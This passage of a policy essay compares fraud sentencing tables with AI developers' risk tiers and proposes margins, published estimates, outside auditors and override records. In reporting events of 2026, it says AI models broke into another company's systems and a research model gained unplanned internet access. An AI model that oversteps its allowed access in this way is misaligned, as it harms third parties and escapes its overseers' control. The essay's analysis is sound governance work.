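Fraud sentences drifted upward because the pressure came from one side. Each scandal gave Congress and the Commission a reason to lengthen the sentences in the table, and the people who would serve them had little influence over either body. AI companies write their own frameworks and would bear the burden of stricter rules, so the ordinary pressure there should be toward leniency.

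The eight changes of 2025 and 2026 only partly support this, since three loosened a framework, three tightened one and two did both. The pattern is clearer by subject. Companies have mostly loosened the rules that could stop them from building or releasing a model, such as Anthropic's promise to pause and OpenAI's unconditional requirements, while adding risks to track, reports to publish and reviews to pass. OpenAI's new review is the main exception among these additions, because a model that fails it should not move forward.

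Companies have also become stricter in practice, even where the text of their policies has not. Anthropic released its 2023 models without the safeguards against biological misuse that it now applies to every leading model. It added them largely because the models became more dangerous, so the change shows that the tiers work as intended, but not that the thresholds have stayed the same.

The tightening in late 2026 followed two incidents at OpenAI. Its models broke into another company's systems in July, and a research model gained limited internet access in September, which led the company to stop training its most capable models for eleven days. OpenAI issued new rules in November. Penalties in the loss table rose in the same way after the savings and loan crisis and after Enron. If AI frameworks follow this pattern, they will loosen gradually while nothing goes wrong and tighten suddenly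 after an accident. Eight changes by three companies are limited evidence, however, and new laws in California and Europe may now make some kinds of loosening harder.

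## Designing AI risk tiers in light of the record

A rule that would have improved the fraud table may be wrong for AI tiers, because developers grade to prevent harm rather than punish it. Courts also grade thousands of past frauds each year, after hearing both sides, while each developer grades a handful of its own models before any harm occurs.

### From punishing to preventing

A court should resolve doubt about a loss in the defendant's favor, but a developer who is unsure about a risk should usually lean toward caution, because an unnecessary safeguard is easier to undo than months in prison.

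Caution also harms people, such as a hospital's security staff who would have used the model to find weaknesses before attackers did. The case for caution is strongest for steps that a company can't undo. A developer can add a filter later, for example, but it can't recall a model's weights after publishing them.

Prosecutors in the crack cases seem to have raised drug weights to reach a sentencing threshold, but AI developers benefit from low grades. An auditor of AI tiers should therefore look hardest at results just below a threshold.

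The lesson about false precision applies more strongly to AI. A fraud costs its victims a definite amount, even if no expert can work it out. A developer grading a new model has no such amount to find and is estimating a chance of harm, though the developer can at least repeat the tests.

So few models are released that it is hard to check whether anyone is grading them well. Suppose a developer releases 30 models, judges each to have a 5 percent chance of being over a dangerous threshold, and eventually learns the truth about all of them. The chance that none was over the threshold is 21 percent if the developer's estimate is right and 74 percent if the true risk is 1 percent per model, so finding none would be weak evidence about which figure is right. The U.S. Sentencing Commission, by contrast, has thousands of new cases to learn from every year, though it has often ignored what they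 showed.

Having few cases also helps in one way. The loss table exists partly because hundreds of judges need a common rule that each can apply quickly. A developer can spend weeks on one model and write a long argument about it, so its tiers don't need to be as mechanical. Equal treatment matters less too. Two people who commit the same fraud have a claim to similar sentences, but a model has no claim to the same treatment as another model. (Rival companies do have an interest in facing the same rules.)

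### Tiers, safeguards and separate harms

A developer should have one tier for each different response. The loss table's sixteen rows gave lawyers fifteen thresholds to argue over, and most of the arguments were about a difference of a few months in the sentence. OpenAI followed this rule when it dropped its Low and Medium levels, which had led to the same action.

Nuclear safety offers a good model for AI risk tiers because it has three ranges of risk, each with a different duty. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) describes how British regulators treat the risk that a plant will kill a member of the public. They call a risk above 1 in 10,000 per year of operation unacceptable and one below 1 in a million broadly acceptable. In the middle range, which many industries use, an operator must keep reducing the risk until the cost of doing more is grossly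 out of proportion to the benefit.

The same rule exposes a weakness in Anthropic's weapons thresholds. The company commits to only modestly stronger protections for novel weapons than for known ones, so the second threshold changes little. Because the threats are so different, strengthening the response to novel weapons would be better than merging the thresholds. Having few tiers means losing early warning, but alert thresholds like Google DeepMind's can restore it.

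Safeguards should also start at different levels of model ability, so that no single test result triggers all of them. The overlapping ranges in the first sentencing guidelines served a similar purpose. An AI developer could begin monitoring for misuse at a low level, add identity checks at a higher one, and restrict the model to vetted customers at the highest.

In the cyberattack tier of METR's *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025), the same test result triggers all the safeguards, but they are due at different times. The developer must protect the weights against most thieves before it develops the model, but it needs identity checks, monitoring and filters only before it releases the model to outsiders. METR wrote the framework from the viewpoint of an imaginary developer, mainly to fit the EU's Code of Practice, and cautions that it isn't necessarily METR's ideal. Giving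 each safeguard its own trigger would mean more thresholds to test, explain and audit. Some safeguards also don't divide into steps, since there is little point in protecting half of a model's weights.

Each kind of harm should have its own grade. Adding everything into one total brought Adelson's recommended sentence to life in prison, and it also hides which harm is the problem. The EU's Code already keeps four risks separate, and a developer could add a grade for a model's behavior, the problem that led OpenAI to shelve GPT-6.1 Astra.

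The drawback of separate limits is that the total risk can grow without anyone noticing. American regulators of rocket launches once had a limit of 30 in a million for each of three dangers (flying debris, toxic gas and blast). According to Koessler and colleagues, they replaced these with one limit of 100 in a million for all three together, which kept the total about the same. An AI developer with ten risk categories, each with a 1 percent yearly limit, would have accepted a total yearly risk of almost 10 percent. It therefore needs a limit on the total as well. Under METR's template, the developer judges each risk and then the overall risk.

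### Estimates and margins

A developer should publish its estimate, and the uncertainty around it, with each tier. Readers could not work out from Anthropic's tier for Mythos 5.2 how close the model had come to the next threshold. A tier alone also doesn't show how good the evidence was. Developers using METR's template forecast when they will reach the next tier by giving 10th, 50th and 90th percentiles and stating their assumptions. Developers could report test results in the same form.

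A risk estimate should specify the attacker's skill level. *Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats* (2026) points out that company thresholds often don't make clear whether the attacker is a novice or an expert. A model that barely helps a beginner may save an expert weeks of work, so a company that tests only with beginners can underestimate the danger.

An attacker could use a precise published report on biological weapons to learn which model is worth misusing and for what, and competitors would learn about the model too. For the most sensitive results, outside reviewers could get the full figures while the public gets a redacted version. That gives up some of the benefit of publishing, because the public then has to trust the reviewers.

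Safeguards should start some distance below the threshold to allow for error, because tests tend to understate a model's ability and developers have little reason to correct them. The fullest proposal comes from a meeting of experts held by the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative. *Risk Tiers* (Caputo, Campos and colleagues, 2025) recommends safety buffers whose size depends on the measurement error in each area, with larger buffers for more dangerous tiers and stronger evidence required from anyone who wants to shrink one. Under METR's template, a margin has to cover the possibility that the model improves after testing, that testers did not draw out its full ability, and that users get around the safeguards.

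None of these proposals includes a recommended size for the margin. A margin also restricts some harmless models, and it creates another line that developers can try to stay under.

### A measurer who does not gain

Whoever measures a harm or risk should not gain from the result. A judge in a fraud case doesn't, but outside checks on AI risk grades are weaker, and where they exist, the developer usually chooses and pays for them.

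There are several ways to strengthen outside review. In *A Frontier AI Risk Management Framework*, Campos, Papadatos and colleagues (2025) propose that independent third parties vet the test methods and run their own tests to verify the results. Since April 2026, Anthropic has required its Long-Term Benefit Trust to approve the company's choice of outside reviewers. The trust is part of Anthropic's governance, but it has less to gain from a quick release than the people running the company.

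Koessler and colleagues suggest dividing an estimate among several people. One assessor would estimate how much a model helps someone think up a biological weapon, and others would do the same for acquiring, growing, preparing and releasing it. No single assessor could then determine the final answer. But small errors multiply. If five assessors each estimate 20 percent too low, the combined estimate would be about a third of the true figure. Five people from the same company could easily err in the same direction.

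Independent testing is expensive, few people are qualified to do it, and auditors need access to information that companies want to keep secret. Enron committed fraud despite having an outside auditor, and Caputo and colleagues warn that outside auditors make corner-cutting less likely but will not end it, and that companies may capture the auditors.

### Reviews and overrides

Developers should review their thresholds on a fixed date, using a method they announce in advance. The loss table has no such schedule, so inflation could make it harsher without a vote. AI abilities change much faster than prices. METR's template calls for a review of the framework at least once a year.

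The method should set the baseline against which developers compare their models. *Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats* criticizes frameworks that compare new models with other recent AI, because each small increase in risk then looks acceptable even as the total danger grows. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) finds that developers use different baselines, which makes their grades hard to compare. Koessler and colleagues point out that if companies include their competitors' expected models in the baseline, each can justify being reckless by pointing to the others. The fixed base years that OpenAI and Anthropic use avoid this problem.

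A yearly review may come too late after an accident. Companies could be allowed to tighten their rules between reviews but not loosen them. However, that would recreate the ratchet that raised fraud sentences after every scandal. To avoid this, any emergency tightening could lapse at the next review unless the company readopts it and gives reasons. One drawback of a fixed review date is that everyone who wants a weaker threshold knows when to ask for it.

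A developer should be able to override a tier if it records the decision and the reasons. Nobody can write a threshold that fits every model, just as the loss table did not fit Adelson. Judges overrode the table unevenly, but they gave reasons that an appeals court could read. OpenAI's leaders can reject the recommendations of its internal safety group, and the same rule would require them to record their reasons each time.

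A record of overrides would also show which thresholds are bad. When judges almost never followed the table for the largest frauds, that was a sign the top rows were wrong. If a company grades only a few models a year, two overrides of the same threshold in the same direction might be enough reason to revisit it. However, written reasons can turn into boilerplate, and a company's lawyers may prefer that nobody write anything down.

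### Four proposals

The four main proposals start from different places. The table shows what triggers safeguards under each, how it handles uncertainty, and who checks.

| Proposal | What triggers safeguards | Uncertainty | Who checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Caputo and colleagues | Expected harm where someone can estimate it, otherwise scenarios or capabilities | A buffer that depends on the size of the error | Outside auditors and government |
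| Koessler and colleagues | Mostly capabilities, with thresholds set partly from an acceptable level of risk | Risk estimates inform a decision but don't settle it | Regulators and outside assessors |
| Campos and colleagues | A measured score, paired with a target for safeguards | Tests designed to give an upper estimate of ability | Independent testers and auditors |
| METR's template | Capability tiers for each risk | A margin for later improvement, weak tests and failed safeguards | Outside evaluators, with some exceptions |

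The Oxford proposal would use numbers where possible and scenarios elsewhere. Its tiers would depend on both likelihood and severity. In one illustration, society might accept an 85 percent chance of a minor harm or a 1 percent chance of a serious one, but not a 95 percent chance of the first or a 5 percent chance of the second. For harms that nobody can quantify, a developer would write a few representative scenarios. The top tier would be a scenario that fully came true, and lower tiers would be partial versions of it.

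Caputo and colleagues think cyberattacks are the best place to start using numbers, because companies have managed that risk for decades, small harms should appear before large ones, and existing reporting systems should catch many of the attacks. The events of 2026 only partly support this. The models' break-ins did only modest damage, but some victims had not noticed them, so a count of reported attacks would have been too low. They also favor grids of likelihood and severity, which can rank risks in the wrong order. Attaching numbers to each cell, as they recommend, lets a reader catch these errors.

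Koessler and colleagues deal most directly with the problem of a bad proxy. Under their approach, a company would first decide how much risk is acceptable, for example how far a model may raise the chance that criminals cause a certain amount of damage. It would then map the steps from a model's capabilities to that damage and set the capability threshold at the level where the risk becomes too high. The company would still base daily decisions mainly on capability tests, which are more reliable than risk estimates. But it would have a record of why each threshold was set where it is, which the loss table has never had, and people could use that record to check whether the threshold is still right.

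Choosing the acceptable level of risk is the hard part. Koessler and colleagues want regulators to ultimately set it because they have the most legitimacy. Other industries offer little guidance, since the yearly probability they accept for an accident that kills 1,000 people ranges from one in a million to one in a hundred billion, depending on the industry and country.

The framework by Campos and colleagues pairs each capability threshold with a target for safeguards. In their hypothetical example, a model that solves 60 percent of Cybench, a set of hacking exercises, would need a certain level of security to keep the chance of $500 million in damage below 1 percent a year. Any two of the three quantities (ability, safeguards and acceptable risk) determine the third. This improves on a capability tier alone, which is the same for a model with or without strong filters.

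The framework is strict, though, because a company that can't meet the target for safeguards must pause development, with no provision for an override. It also depends on linking a test score to dollars of damage, which Campos and colleagues concede is difficult with current methods. The score is uncertain too, since Cybench has 40 tasks and a model that solves 24 of them could have a true success rate of anywhere from about 45 to 75 percent. Companies could more easily adopt another of Campos and colleagues' ideas, which is to do most of the risk work before the final training run, when there is no release date to protect.

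METR's template covers more of the design rules than the others, including margins, yearly reviews and limits on overall risk. Because it is a template, it leaves many of the hard numbers blank. Its biological tier has a useful way to handle weak evidence. Several companies have treated models such as Claude Opus 4 as possibly dangerous. Under the template, a developer presumes that any model with similar test scores also belongs in the tier, unless better evidence shows otherwise. Developers therefore treat uncertain cases cautiously without having to prove danger. The risk is that every company adopts the first company's guess.

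### Numbers or words

The best argument against numerical tiers is that nobody could check the numbers. To show with 95 percent confidence that the yearly chance of a disaster is below 1 percent, a company would need about 300 years without one. American aviation regulators do set a numerical limit of less than one catastrophic failure per billion flight hours, or about 114,000 years of continuous flying by one aircraft. But aircraft engineers can test a valve thousands of times and study a large fleet. AI companies have only a handful of models, each different from the last, and no past cases of the worst harms.

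A risk estimate that nobody can check is also easy to manipulate. Koessler and colleagues warn that a company can exploit the uncertainty to get the estimate it wants, with "an added veneer of plausibility". The Olis case shows how much an estimate can change when the method changes. Harms without a number also tend to be left out, as emotional distress was from the fraud table.

One argument for using numbers is that a company accepts some probability of harm every time it releases a model, whether or not it writes that probability down. If two reviewers agree that a model doesn't "significantly" help attackers, one may mean a 2 percent increase in successful attacks and the other 30 percent, and neither will find out. METR's numerical estimate of how much AI had sped up Anthropic's research gave critics a specific claim to dispute, which "somewhat faster" would not have.

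Numbers also let a company compare dangers and decide whether to spend its next safety dollar on biology or hacking. A company that sets the acceptable number before seeing the test results can't decide afterward that whatever it found was fine, though it may still be tempted to bend the estimate. Current commitments are vague. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) gave OpenAI's framework 16 percent for setting a risk tolerance, a stated limit on acceptable risk. One complaint was that OpenAI defines severe harm as the death or grave injury of "thousands" without specifying how many thousands.

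The two cases conflict less than they seem to, because a company can publish a risk estimate without using it to trigger safeguards. The worst results in the fraud table came from automatically converting an uncertain figure into months of prison, while recording the figure did little harm by itself. For now, AI companies should therefore publish numerical estimates with wide ranges and use capability tests to trigger safeguards, which is close to what Koessler and colleagues recommend. Estimates could play a larger role in triggering safeguards in cybersecurity first, if better incident reporting makes it possible to check them.

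### A model near a cyberattack threshold

Suppose a developer wants to know whether a model it has trained has crossed a cyberattack threshold. As in METR's template, the threshold is the length of hacking task that a model can complete half the time, measured by how long the task takes a typical human expert. METR's 2025 draft set the threshold at eight hours. Models have improved a great deal since then, so suppose it is now 40 hours.

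The model scores 30 hours, with a 95 percent range from 15 to 60. If the errors are normally distributed on a log scale, there is about a 21 percent chance that the model's true ability is above 40 hours.

Suppose that releasing a model above the line without safeguards would cause $400 million in extra damage to hospitals, banks and other targets, and that safeguards such as identity checks and filters would prevent that damage. If the model is below the line, the safeguards would cost $20 million in lost sales and blocked legitimate work. A wrong release is then 20 times as bad as unnecessary safeguards, so the developer should apply them whenever the chance that the model is above the line exceeds about 5 percent.

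| Rule | What the developer does | Expected damage to targets | Expected cost to developer and customers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safeguards only from 40 hours | Releases without safeguards | $84 million | None |
| Safeguards from 22 hours | Adds safeguards | None | $16 million |
| Published range with no fixed response | Decides for itself | $84 million or none | None or $16 million |

With the single sharp threshold of 40, the model's score of 30 lets the company release it without safeguards and report that it is below the line. The company saves money, its customers get a more useful product, and the people who might be attacked bear the risk without knowing it. The company also has no reason to run a better test, whereas a score of 41 would have given it a strong reason to look for a flaw in the test and run it again.

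With a margin, the safeguards start where the chance that a model is over the line reaches about 5 percent, which on this test is a score of 22 hours. The model scored above that, so the company applies them. The likely targets of attacks gain most. Security researchers who use the model to defend networks lose something, and so does the company if a competitor without a margin takes its customers.

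The margin also gives the company a reason to make its tests more precise. If it narrowed the range from a factor of two either way to a factor of 1.5, the safeguards would start at 28 hours instead of 22, and a model that scored 25 would no longer need them. The company would gain just as much by claiming more precision than it has, so someone outside the company should check the range as well as the score. If the upper side of the range were as wide as METR's was for Claude Opus 4.5, the safeguards would have to start at about 12 hours, which would put many harmless models in the upper tier.

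A company could still shave a score of 23 down to 21 to stay below the margin, but this does much less harm than shaving 41 down to 39 under the sharp threshold. At 40 hours, the model has a one-half chance of being dangerous, so the targets bear an expected loss of $200 million. At 22 hours, their expected loss is about $19 million, roughly what the safeguards would cost, so a mistake there matters least.

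If the company publishes only the range, it can still release the model without safeguards, but other people can act on the 21 percent. A hospital might install security updates sooner, an insurer might raise its prices, and a regulator might ask questions. After an attack, victims could use the figure in court, which gives the company a reason to act beforehand but also to report a lower number. Criminals would learn that breaking the model's rules may be worth the effort.

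Using the margin and the published range together seems best here. The margin determines what happens by default, and the range lets outsiders judge whether the margin is wide enough. The result depends on the assumed costs. If the likely damage were only $40 million, or twice the cost of the safeguards, the company should apply them only when the chance of danger is above one third, so it would be right to release this model without them. Most disputes over margins are probably about the ratio of damage to safeguard cost, and a company that publishes its ratio lets people argue about it openly.

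### Where companies and governments could adopt the rules

The companies write their own frameworks, so they could adopt all eight rules themselves, but they would bear most of the burden alone. A common rule would spread that burden, and the earliest chance for one in the United States is a set of standards due by January 31, 2027.

On September 29, 2026, President Trump and the heads of six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence ("Super Intelligence" is the administration's name for AI). *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes the accord's four layers of protection. Each company should have internal controls that monitor what its models can do and how they behave, an internal team that checks the controls, an external auditor, and an independent board committee that receives the reports. The signatories also agreed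 to meet regularly to set standards.

On December 3 the administration agreed on dates with Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX. Stan (2026) lists the dates in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*. By December 31 each company should have formed its team, hired its auditor and announced a timetable for its technical controls. By January 31 it should have minimum standards for those controls in place, and it aims for the board committee to have met. The White House called these standards "minimum internal standards for internal controls", according to The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*. The controls are meant, among other things, to keep models from getting into computer systems in unexpected ways.

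The accord therefore provides an outside measurer and a body to read its reports, two of the things AI grading most lacks. But it has no tiers, and its commitments are voluntary. Trump called them morally binding while saying that AI firms should police themselves. The auditors have no deadline. Because the standards are internal, six companies could write six different ones, and the public might not see them. In September CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* reported that the administration had still not released a voluntary testing framework it had finalized in August.

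The rules about estimates and margins fit better in Europe, because the EU's Code of Practice already requires measurable tiers and risk estimates, and its signatories send reports on their models to the EU's AI Office. One regulator that sees every developer's estimates could compare them with what later happened, which would partly solve the problem of small numbers. The Office could ask every developer to report results in the same form, with a range. In California, a company could put its review date and method in the framework that SB 53 already requires it to publish.

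The record of overrides is probably the easiest of the eight rules to add to the January standards. It needs no new test and reveals no dangerous information. The board committees that the companies aim to convene that month could ask for the first record.
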